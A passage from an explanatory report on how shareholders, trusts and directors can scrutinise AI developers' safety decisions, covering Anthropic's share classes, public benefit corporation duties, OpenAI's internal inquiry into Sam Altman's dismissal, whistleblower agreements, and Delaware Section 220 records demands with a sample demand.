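| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% on matters put to stockholders generally | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
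| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The name "Class N" can mislead anyone comparing OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Class N shares carry the right to appoint the board, while Anthropic's normally have no vote.

Unlike a section 367 plaintiff, the trust can replace the directors it elected without going to court or showing that they broke a duty. How much control this gives it depends on whether it fills its seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by loops (2026), the board had seven seats in early October 2026, four of them for the trust to fill. But one of the four had been empty since May, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three. If they split evenly, the chief executive could normally break the tie.

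Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which the Swiss magazine took from The Wall Street Journal, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. The LessWrong post suggests an indirect route. Under the charter in force before the share sale, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumed that this was to let the trust act through its directors. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, has explicit authority to halt a release.

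The founders' single share controls the election of the remaining directors and most other shareholder votes. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, it follows the split in Class A holders' votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters article, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. New shareholders would then need more than one election to replace most of the board.

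The trust's share has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the employees' otherwise limited vote would be important in a dispute between the founders and the trustees. Before the share sale, the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent, and loops presumed that any such mechanism was in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public in early October, nor was a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trust chooses directors. A shareholder who believed the trustees were neglecting the mission would need the trust agreement to know who could enforce their duties, who could change them and by what vote.

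Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. People with that experience may be good at noticing when managers hide something from a board, but they would probably need technical help to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

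Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In a suit over a launch, this committee's papers would be an obvious source of evidence on whether the directors had informed themselves.

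Public investors are unlikely to change Anthropic's leadership by voting, so their useful rights are to demand records and, if they hold at least $2 million of stock, to sue over how the board balances profit against the public's interests. The share sale also gave the public more information, because Anthropic had to describe its share classes and governance in the registration statement.

### What xAI gave up

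Elon Musk's AI company xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which has its own version of these rules, but gave up that status. When a Delaware public benefit corporation does the same, its shareholders generally lose the directors' duty to balance the public's interests against profit, the regular statement on the company's public benefit, and the right to sue if the directors do not attempt the balance.

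Shareholders of an ordinary corporation can still demand records and sue directors who ignore serious risks to the company, and they don't need 2% of the stock to do so. But they have to present danger to the public as a danger to the business, for instance because it could lead to lawsuits or fines. This argument is weak if a reckless launch was likely to be very profitable even after the company paid for the harm. In that case, a PBC's shareholders could still object that the directors had disregarded the people affected.

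A Delaware company can abandon PBC status fairly easily. The PBC sections require no special vote, so the company follows the ordinary procedure for amending its charter unless it has adopted a stricter one. A developer's PBC status therefore lasts only as long as those who control its board and its votes want to keep it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they include a nonprofit and a trust, respectively, that exist partly to protect the mission.

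### Whether PBC status makes safety promises enforceable

Supporters of the form can reasonably point out that a PBC's directors have a legal duty to consider the people their models affect, which a published safety policy alone would not give them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described Anthropic as wanting a legal structure that could commit it to safety while allowing profits for investors, and PBC status as the first step. Axios called that status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and wrote that it might lead some investors to value the stock less. The objection that only giant investors have standing is also much weaker now that $2 million of stock can be enough to sue Anthropic.

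The duty to balance interests is usually less specific than a safety promise. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and releases one without the test. Breaking the promise does not in itself breach section 365. If the directors knew about the missing test, discussed the danger and decided that other safeguards were sufficient, a court would probably defer to them. If managers falsely told the board that the test had taken place, the directors could say that they had relied on the report in good faith. The plaintiffs would have their best case if nobody on the board had asked about the test. They could then argue that the directors had not informed themselves about the people the model might harm, and use the broken promise as evidence that the board should have known what to ask.

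Such a case depends on records of what the directors read and discussed. After *Drakes Landing*, Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advised boards to record in their minutes how they had considered each of the three interests. A board that follows this advice will be harder to sue but will also leave better evidence of who knew about a danger. However, the minutes might contain only a standard paragraph that lawyers insert before every launch, and then the underlying test reports and messages would matter more.

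PBC status offers more reliable protection to directors who want to be cautious. An ordinary corporation's board must generally seek the best price for stockholders when it sells the company. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such overriding duty. The board of an AI developer organized as a PBC could therefore choose a buyer with a good safety record over one that offered more money, and stockholders who sued would have to overcome section 365(b). That section would also help a board that delayed a profitable release, but a board that prefers to move fast can rely on it too.

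A company could go further than the statute requires to let shareholders enforce its safety promises. It could write specific promises into its charter and, as section 365(c) allows, provide there that a director's failure to balance competing interests counts as disloyalty. It could also publish its benefit statement every year and have an outside body certify it. Shareholders would then have a definite promise to enforce, regular facts to check it against, and a chance of recovering damages from directors who ignored it.

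## What the company's own inquiry can establish

An AI developer has usually started investigating itself before anyone outside the company sees a document. It can work faster than a court or a regulator because it already holds the records and can tell its employees to cooperate. But the company's leaders choose the investigators, set their questions and decide what the public learns. Shareholders and officials who investigate later often look for what the first inquiry missed or kept private.

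### How a company sets up an inquiry

A serious internal inquiry typically goes through these steps:

1. The board appoints a committee of directors, who should have had no part in the events.
2. The committee hires a law firm and sets its mandate, including the events and period it should examine.
3. The lawyers collect messages, minutes and other documents, and interview directors, executives and staff.
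4. They report their findings to the committee, in writing or orally.
5. The committee makes recommendations to the board, which decides what to publish.

The mandate the board gives its lawyers largely determines what they find. Suppose a developer released a model without a test it had promised. If the board asks only whether the chief executive misled it, the lawyers might never open the test logs. If it asks whether the company followed its testing policy, they would start with the logs. The lawyers also can't compel anyone to testify. An employee who refuses an interview risks dismissal, but a former employee can decline.

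A board may also appoint a special litigation committee after a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, to decide whether the suit should continue.

### What attorney-client privilege keeps private

Companies usually give this work to lawyers, partly because attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential any communications made to get legal advice. The leading case on internal inquiries is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's lawyers sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed 86 people. The company reported some of the payments to the authorities but refused to give the U.S. tax agency the questionnaires and interview notes.

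The Supreme Court ruled for Upjohn, extending attorney-client privilege to lower-ranking employees who speak to the company's lawyers on their superiors' instructions, since they often have the information the lawyers need. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who act on the lawyers' advice, fearing that a broader rule would create a "zone of silence". The Supreme Court also made the lawyers' interview notes very hard to obtain, because the notes reveal what the lawyers thought important. It did not decide whether the privilege covers interviews with former employees. State courts apply their own versions of these rules.

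The privilege covers what an employee told the lawyers, but the employee must still disclose the facts when questioned by someone with the legal power to demand them. Suppose an engineer tells the company's lawyer that a manager cancelled a safety test. A plaintiff can't demand the lawyer's notes, but in discovery can ask the engineer whether the manager cancelled the test and can request the manager's original message. Outsiders therefore have to repeat much of the work, after first finding out whom to question. Upjohn gave the tax agency a list of the people its lawyers had interviewed, but readers of a published summary rarely get such a list.

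The privilege over the lawyers' findings belongs to the company, so the current board decides whether to waive it. A director who has left can't release the findings without permission. Publishing too much can waive the privilege over related material, which gives a board a legal reason to keep its summary short.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, as directors. In the statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit the same day.

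Murati pushed for Altman and Brockman's return over the weekend, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that the two men would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday about 700 employees threatened to leave OpenAI.

On November 21, the board agreed to take Altman back. Fortune (2023) reported that Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, was the only director who stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman formally returned on November 29. Fortune also reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped dismiss Altman, had by then expressed regret and was no longer a director.

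The threat of losing most of the staff had reversed the board's decision within five days.

### What WilmerHale found

The departing directors had demanded an inquiry, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Decoder's interview with the journalist, who investigated these events for The New Yorker. A committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry. They interviewed several law firms before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to an update from OpenAI (2023).

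The committee hired the firm on December 8, 2023, to review the events surrounding the dismissal, and the lawyers also examined other issues they identified during the review. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses. OpenAI published a short summary on March 8, 2024, but did not give the exact number of interviews.

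WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board had led to his dismissal, and that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire him, and the board expressed full confidence in his leadership.

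These findings are narrower than they may appear. If Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, the directors could keep him, but they may still have had good reason to dismiss him. Confirming that they gave their real reasons also does not establish whether he had misled them. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* how little the summary explained about the loss of trust. According to press accounts, Sutskever had given fellow directors about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives, none of which the summary discusses.

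WilmerHale found that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This finding is about the directors' motives and does not establish whether OpenAI had tested its models properly. Readers can't tell from the summary whether the lawyers examined the testing.

Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley responded to the summary publicly, saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. In a podcast interview that May, Toner alleged that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. In reply, Taylor cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not motivated Altman's dismissal.

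Both accounts could be true. Directors with no complaint about a particular product might still stop trusting a chief executive who misinformed them about safety procedures. Lawyers could reasonably classify this as a problem of trust, but it would also be a governance breakdown, because a board can't oversee safety if it has the wrong information. To settle the question, an investigator would need to compare what Altman told the directors with what OpenAI was doing. Former directors criticised Altman's honesty again at Musk's trial in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, 2026), but the verdict did not address it.

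Accounts conflict on whether WilmerHale wrote a report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted one, which OpenAI did not publish. Two years later, Tech Brew, relaying The New Yorker's investigation, reported that the inquiry had produced no written report, and Farrow said the lawyers had delivered their findings only in oral briefings. The later accounts are probably right, because they address the question directly, while the earlier one may have used "report" loosely. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the committee but no report.

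### What current and former staff could say

Former employees might have filled some of these gaps, but OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged them from speaking. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that one agreement she had seen banned departing employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

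These agreements were still in force when WilmerHale finished its review. A former employee who had signed one might have been willing to talk to the company's own lawyers, but would have risked losing a large sum of money by publicly criticising the summary's omissions.

After Piper's article appeared in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, in a reply quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents containing such provisions, some reportedly signed by Altman. Gizmodo noted that the documents complicated executives' claims of ignorance, and that some departing employees had only a week to decide. A signature does not prove that the signer read the document, but it gives an investigator a reason to question the signer's account.

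On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. NBC Los Angeles (2024) quoted the company's promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. The release covered a majority of former staff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), so some may have remained bound.

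The agreements also raised the question of whether staff could speak to the government. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US securities regulator to act against the agreements, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

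OpenAI's current rules are clearer. Its January policy (OpenAI, 2026) allows staff to report concerns to an outside authority, such as Congress or California's attorney general, without telling the company first. OpenAI still bans current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

OpenAI's internal response to a report depends on how it classifies the report. If someone alleges misconduct, which includes intentional violations of AI safety policies, an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. If someone raises a safety concern, such as noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may pass the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI does not consider this "a formal investigation". An employee who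 believes the company skipped a test might therefore get a factual inquiry only by alleging that someone broke the rules on purpose.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, considered this policy the most comprehensive any leading developer had published. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the policy did not rule out OpenAI invoking attorney-client privilege over reports and investigations. The policy also did not explain how an employee could appeal, and it had no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

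Staff may still fear the consequences of speaking. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. Korbak said the company had told him orally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three warned that colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

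The law may not protect employees who go to an outside evaluator. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explains that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or within their company, but not those who disclose information to private third parties or the press.

### Judging an internal inquiry

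A reader who sees only a company's announcement can still check several things:

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| Independence | Whether the directors in charge took part in the events or have a stake in the outcome |
| Scope | Whether the mandate covers the safety commitment in dispute |
| Access to staff | Whether investigators spoke to junior and former employees, and whether those people can speak freely afterwards |
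| Written report | Whether a full text exists, and who has it |
| Publication | Whether readers can see the evidence behind each conclusion |

The WilmerHale review had some independence. WilmerHale was an outside firm, and Taylor and Summers had not been on the board that dismissed Altman. But the two directors had joined under the same deal that brought Altman back, and he had returned to work before they hired the firm. A finding that he should go would have undone that deal and might have provoked another staff revolt. The directors therefore had strong reasons to prefer a finding that he should stay, though this doesn't show that they acted in bad faith.

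Outside investigators need enough time as well as permission. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days, which Nolan notes critics thought was too short. With so little time, outside investigators depend heavily on employees to tell them which records matter.

When a company keeps its findings private, outsiders may demand them later. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on a separate internal review, in which the company's audit committee examined potential conflicts of interest involving Altman and others. It also asked for all documents about the audit committee since 2015. A request like this is more useful if someone wrote the findings down. A later board could also waive the privilege and publish a written report, but if the lawyers gave only oral briefings, the board would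 have to rely on their notes and on what the directors remembered.

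## Demanding the company's books and records

A shareholder who doubts a company's account of its conduct can ask to see some of its records before suing. For Delaware corporations, including OpenAI Group and Anthropic, this right comes from Section 220 of the state's corporation law. Owning one share is enough. The shareholders who challenged MPower's board sued without first asking for records, and the judge held that against them. Since March 2025, the right has mainly covered records of what directors saw and decided. Messages between staff, which may be the best evidence of who ignored a warning, are much harder to get.

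Section 220 doesn't apply to members of an LLC, whose rights depend on their operating agreement, or to shareholders of companies incorporated in Texas or Nevada, which have their own limits on inspecting records.

### Ownership, purpose and a credible basis

The shareholder must first prove ownership. Someone who holds shares through a broker must attach evidence, such as an account statement, and swear that it is a true copy. An employee with unexercised stock options does not own stock yet. The demand must be in writing and under oath, and must go to the company's registered office in Delaware or its main place of business. If a lawyer sends it, it must include a power of attorney.

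The demand must also state a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. Valuing one's shares and investigating mismanagement both qualify. Warning the public about a dangerous model probably doesn't qualify on its own, but a stockholder could investigate whether directors breached their duties by releasing it.

At a public benefit corporation, those duties include balancing profit against the public's interests. A shareholder's demand for records should not fail just because they own too few shares to sue over that balance, though the company might raise that objection. *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the Delaware Supreme Court has not required shareholders to prove that the wrongdoing they want to investigate is actionable.

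A shareholder who wants to inspect a company's records to investigate suspected wrongdoing needs some evidence of it. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Security First Corporation v. U.S. Die Casting and Development Company* established that the evidence must give a "credible basis" for the suspicion, but need not prove that anyone did wrong. Delaware courts call this the lowest burden of proof in the state's law. Suspicion alone is still not enough, and one investor's demand failed for that reason in December 2025.

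Peter Trematerra invested about $1.5 million in The Affinity Project, a software startup that he understood would help autistic children. For years its founder sent him enthusiastic messages about large clients and imminent deals, and told him that his investment had at least quadrupled. The company then valued its shares at $4.75, the price it had charged for some of them in 2017. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project, Inc*, the magistrate (Hume, 2025) found no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, because the founder had expressed hopes rather than made concrete promises. A shareholder who relied on a chief executive's optimism about AI safety would have the same problem. A false statement that staff had completed a particular test would be much better evidence.

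Lawsuits and official investigations can also provide a credible basis. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, by Holmes, Crough and Lyons, describes a July 2025 ruling in favour of an Amazon shareholder who wanted to investigate alleged anticompetitive practices. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted lawsuits and investigations that had advanced beyond untested allegations, even though no court had decided whether Amazon was liable. California's suit against OpenAI may be too recent to have advanced that far. A shareholder could strengthen a demand with METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack, or with Kolter's sworn testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed.

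Much of what the public knows about disputes inside AI developers comes from unnamed employees talking to journalists. A dispute over Paramount Global, the media company, raised the issue of whether a shareholder can rely on such reports. Rhode Island's public pension system suspected that Paramount's directors had skewed negotiations to sell the company. Some of its evidence came from news stories that cited confidential sources and appeared after it had demanded the company's records.

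Courts normally consider only the evidence in the demand and the information the shareholder had at the time, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220* (2026) explains. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3-2 for the pension system. Rosenello and Brown, in *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision*, read the ruling as allowing later evidence only in exceptional circumstances. Reynolds's *Delaware justices divide over issue of post demand news stories* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected Paramount's argument that the news stories were too unreliable to use.

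Paramount's case arose under the older version of Section 220, but courts still use the credible-basis test under the new one. Even so, a shareholder should collect press reports before making a demand rather than count on adding them later.

### From the demand to a court order

The demand has to describe its purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity". Wright (2025) gave the first detailed interpretation of the amended law in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, a magistrate's report on a dispute at an events platform, and did not consider this requirement a high threshold. The company must be able to understand why the shareholder wants the records and what sort of documents to look for. A request for the papers a safety committee saw before approving a named model should pass, but a request for everything about safety probably wouldn't.

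If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. These cases are meant to be quick, and Wright mentioned a target of 60 to 90 days. But Trematerra waited about four and a half months from filing suit to the magistrate's report, and the Dayforce shareholders waited almost seven. Either side can then ask a judge to review the report. A Section 220 demand is therefore unlikely to produce records in time to stop a launch.

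Shareholders should also avoid filing their main lawsuit too early. In *Mu v. GenScript Corporation*, a magistrate in the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the plaintiff had made the inspection pointless by suing over the underlying dispute.

A company that agrees to hand over records may attach conditions. Before the 2025 amendment, inspections carried no presumption of confidentiality (Delaware Lawyer, 2020). The statute now expressly allows reasonable restrictions on how a shareholder uses and distributes the records, and lets the company redact passages not specifically related to the shareholder's stated purpose. The company can also require the shareholder to agree that the records count as part of any complaint they later file. This prevents a plaintiff from quoting one damaging sentence without its context, and lets the company rely on the rest of the file when it asks a court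 to dismiss the case.

A shareholder who learns that a safety committee never saw an alarming test result may therefore be unable to give the minutes to a journalist. Before signing a confidentiality agreement, they could ask for an explicit exception for reports to the attorney general. These terms can be difficult to negotiate. The Affinity Project offered Trematerra several categories of financial records, but the two sides could not agree on whether he could use them against the founder's brother, his financial adviser. Hume decided that Trematerra could use identical records if he obtained them from another source.

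### What SB 21 put on the list

The amendment was part of Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025). Before it, the statute did not define "books and records". It now limits them to nine categories:

| Record | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, with any agreement it incorporates | None |
| Current bylaws, with any agreement they incorporate | None |
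| Minutes of stockholders' meetings and their written consents | Three years before the demand |
| Communications to stockholders generally | Three years before the demand |
| Minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of their actions | None |
| Materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took | None |
| Annual financial statements | Three years before the demand |
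| Agreements that give stockholders certain control rights, under Section 122(18) | None |
| Directors' and officers' independence questionnaires | None |

Shareholders can also ask for the company's shareholder list and, in some circumstances, a subsidiary's books and records. The new rules do not apply to demands made on or before February 17, 2025, or to cases already in court by then.

The list has two limits that matter in a safety dispute. First, it covers materials given to directors only if they relate to "actions taken" by the board or committee. If a safety committee heard a briefing about a model but made no decision, the company could argue that the slides are not on the list. Second, a record must relate to the shareholder's purpose. Trematerra asked for 25 categories of records and got five. He did not get board minutes, although they are on the list, because his only proper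 purpose was to value and consider selling his shares. A shareholder investigating a model's release should therefore state that purpose in the demand and not merely ask to value their stock.

The statute sets no time limit for board minutes, which helps someone investigating an old decision, but a court can still impose one. When Robert Moran, Unation's former chief executive and largest outside stockholder, asked for board minutes from any period, Wright limited the request to three years.

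### When minutes are missing

A company might avoid this list by not keeping minutes. Section 220(f) therefore lets the court order the company to produce the "functional equivalent" of certain missing records: minutes, stockholders' consents, records of board action, annual financial statements and, at listed companies, independence questionnaires. The shareholder can obtain only what is necessary and essential to their purpose.

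Wright defined a functional equivalent as one or more documents that together contain substantially the same information as the missing record and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. Unation had not defended itself in court. It had refused to give Moran basic records while he was chief executive, and Wright inferred from this that some of them did not exist. Instead of financial statements, Moran could therefore see tax returns, a table of who owned the company's stock, and the papers behind its valuations.

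Suppose an AI developer's safety committee approved a launch in a group chat and kept no minutes. The messages in which members voted might be a record of committee action or, if not, the functional equivalent of minutes. Engineers' messages about the same launch would be harder to fit into either category.

Brief minutes create more difficulty than missing ones. Dayforce, a payroll software company, agreed in August 2025 to a $12.3 billion takeover by funds affiliated with the investment firm Thoma Bravo. Its shareholders wanted emails and notes about closed board sessions for which the company had no separate minutes. The proxy statement it sent them before their vote described discussions in those sessions that its ordinary minutes left out. Mitchell refused the request because the lack of separate minutes did not prove that any other record existed or that the shareholders needed it.

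### The "compelling need" exception

Under Section 220(g), a court can order records outside the list if the shareholder:

1. meets the ordinary requirements for a demand;
2. shows a "compelling need" for specific records;
3. proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential to their purpose.

Clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable and free from serious doubt. This is a much higher standard than the credible basis needed to start an investigation.

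The statute does not define "compelling need". Wright and Hume both looked to an older Delaware case about when a litigant can see an opposing lawyer's private opinions. Wright concluded that the records must be pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and contain information unavailable from the listed records or elsewhere. Wright doubted that this added anything to the third requirement, but Hume thought the word "compelling" raised the standard. Both still allowed some records beyond the list. Trematerra was granted tax returns, valuations, and documents showing the company's assets and liabilities. Moran was granted a fourth year of audited accounts, if they existed.

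These decisions may make the exception look easier to use than it is. Trematerra and Moran needed financial records to value stock in private companies, and Wright accepted Moran's allegations as true because Unation had defaulted. The Dayforce case was more like a dispute over what executives had told one another. Dayforce said in its proxy statement that no executive had discussed a future job with Thoma Bravo before the company signed the takeover agreement. But the day after the announcement, the chief executive, David Ossip, posted that "This will continue to be fun!!" and told reporters he was not leaving.

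Mitchell found this suspicious enough to justify an investigation, but did not order the company to produce informal communications about Ossip's future role. The shareholders already had board papers and the proxy statement, so they hadn't shown that the informal communications were the only meaningful source of information. Mitchell did order the company to produce financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings.

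Similarly, a shareholder in an AI developer who wants messages about a skipped test may have to prove that the messages exist and matter before reading them. Evidence about a specific document would help. For example, a shareholder investigating the Hugging Face attack could ask for the June 27 advice that stopping OpenAI's evaluation "was not required", and for the replies to it. That request would be stronger than one for all staff messages about the evaluation, but it could still fail if the board's papers covered the same events.

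### Directors' emails under the older law

Even before SB 21, shareholders did not usually get emails. But in a 2019 case involving the software company Palantir, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a lower court was wrong to refuse a shareholder all emails about changes to an investors' agreement. Palantir had conducted much of its business by email, so formal papers alone would not have explained what happened.

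The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had better formal records. A magistrate let a shareholder inspect only formal board documents, and a judge, Will (2025), reviewed that decision in *Richard Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc*. The law firm Morris James (2026) explained that the older statute governed the case and that, even under that statute, access to directors' emails was the exception. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed Will's ruling on June 26, 2026, in a brief order by Traynor (2026).

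Paramount's shareholders fared better. After the pension system won its appeal, the Court of Chancery ordered Paramount to produce the emails of three special committee members but not officers' files, according to Hoodline (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The court also decided this case under the older law, and someone making the same request today would have to show a compelling need.

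### Why Delaware changed the law

SB 21 became law on March 25, 2025, after passing the state Senate 20 to 0 and the House 32 to 7 (LegiScan, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code*, 2025). Supporters objected to how Section 220 worked in practice. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, argue that demands had become more common and extensive, and that some inspections almost amounted to full discovery.

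A defined list could also reduce disputes over what a company must produce. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) explain that the amendment, which Zeberkiewicz helped draft, specifies the core documents. Wright thought one aim of the amendment was to end "trench warfare", in which companies resisted even legitimate requests. Shareholders also benefit if companies hand over their minutes without resisting.

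The day after the bill's introduction, the law professors Talley, Sanga and Rauterberg questioned how far it went, asking in an essay listed on Columbia Law School's *Section 220* page whether it was a bold reform or "the Beginning of an Unraveling". The change also makes emails harder to get. Emails can show what directors said before lawyers revised it for the minutes, which are the company's own, often carefully edited, account of its decisions. Hoodline reported that investors in the Paramount case considered informal conversations key to testing whether the deal favoured controlling parties over other shareholders.

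SB 21 gives companies a reason to keep proper minutes, because a court can order substitutes if minutes are missing. But the law also makes it safer to discuss awkward subjects outside the boardroom. Holmes and colleagues advise companies to produce formal board materials and resist requests for emails.

The change is particularly damaging in AI safety disputes. A merger normally produces many board papers, but executives may approve a model without involving directors. Most developers in the earlier comparison of safety frameworks had no oversight by a board-level risk committee, so the listed records might contain nothing about a particular launch.

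In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. As Wright had noted while the appeal was pending, the challengers were contesting the act's protections for transactions involving conflicted directors and controlling shareholders, and its application to past events. The court did not rule on the act's limits on inspection.

### A director's wider right

Section 220(d) gives each director a separate right to inspect the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. It covers "other corporate records" as well as the listed records that shareholders can inspect, so a director can ask for test logs and staff messages. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. The Court of Chancery can order an inspection quickly and set conditions on it.

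A director can use this right without the rest of the board's support. Sascha Mornell, a co-founder and director of the boat rental company Getmyboat, demanded its books and records as a director in December 2025 and later took the company to court, according to *Plaintiff Sascha Mornell's Response to Motion to Consolidate*.

Before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Helen Toner, a director of the nonprofit, could have used this right to demand records and check his statements to the board about safety processes against them. WilmerHale later found that there had been no full inquiry, and those records could have supplied part of one.

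A formal demand would have had drawbacks. It might have alerted Altman to the board's concerns, and the nonprofit could have argued that test records belonged to the separate company that ran the business. Directors could also use the right only while on the board, so once Toner and the other departing directors had left, they could not use it to check WilmerHale's findings.

A dissenting director of OpenAI Group or Anthropic would be in a stronger position today, because each is its group's main operating company. Zico Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board, has no director's right to OpenAI Group's records and has to rely on the access that the attorneys general negotiated for the nonprofit.

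### A sample demand about a model release

Suppose Example AI, a Delaware corporation, promised in its safety policy to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The safety committee of its board approved a model, M, before staff had finished the test. A shareholder might write:

> I own 300 shares of Example AI, Inc., as the attached account statement shows. Under Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, I demand to inspect and copy the records listed below. My purpose is to investigate whether directors or officers breached their duties when the safety committee approved the release of Model M on September 14, 2026. The company promised in its policy to run a biological-weapons test before release. According to the company's October 2 report, staff did not finish that test until September 25. I make this demand in good faith, and I affirm under penalty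 of perjury that the statements in this demand are true and that the attached account statement is a true and correct copy.

The company's report provides the credible basis. The list of records could then include the following:

| Record requested | On the statutory list? |
|---|---|
| Minutes of committee meetings about Model M from July 1 to September 14 | Yes |
| The committee's resolution approving the release | Yes, as a record of committee action |
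| Test summaries and slides the committee received before approving the release | Yes, as materials connected with an action |
| Slides from an August briefing after which the committee took no action | Uncertain |
| Independence questionnaires of the committee's members | Yes, if they relate to a suspected conflict of interest |
| Messages in which members approved the release, if no minutes exist | Possibly, as a record of action or a substitute for minutes |
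| The head of testing's September 12 email warning the chief executive that the test was unfinished | Probably not, but the best candidate for the "compelling need" exception |
| Staff chat messages about Model M | Probably not |
| Raw logs of the biological-weapons test | Probably not, unless the committee received them |

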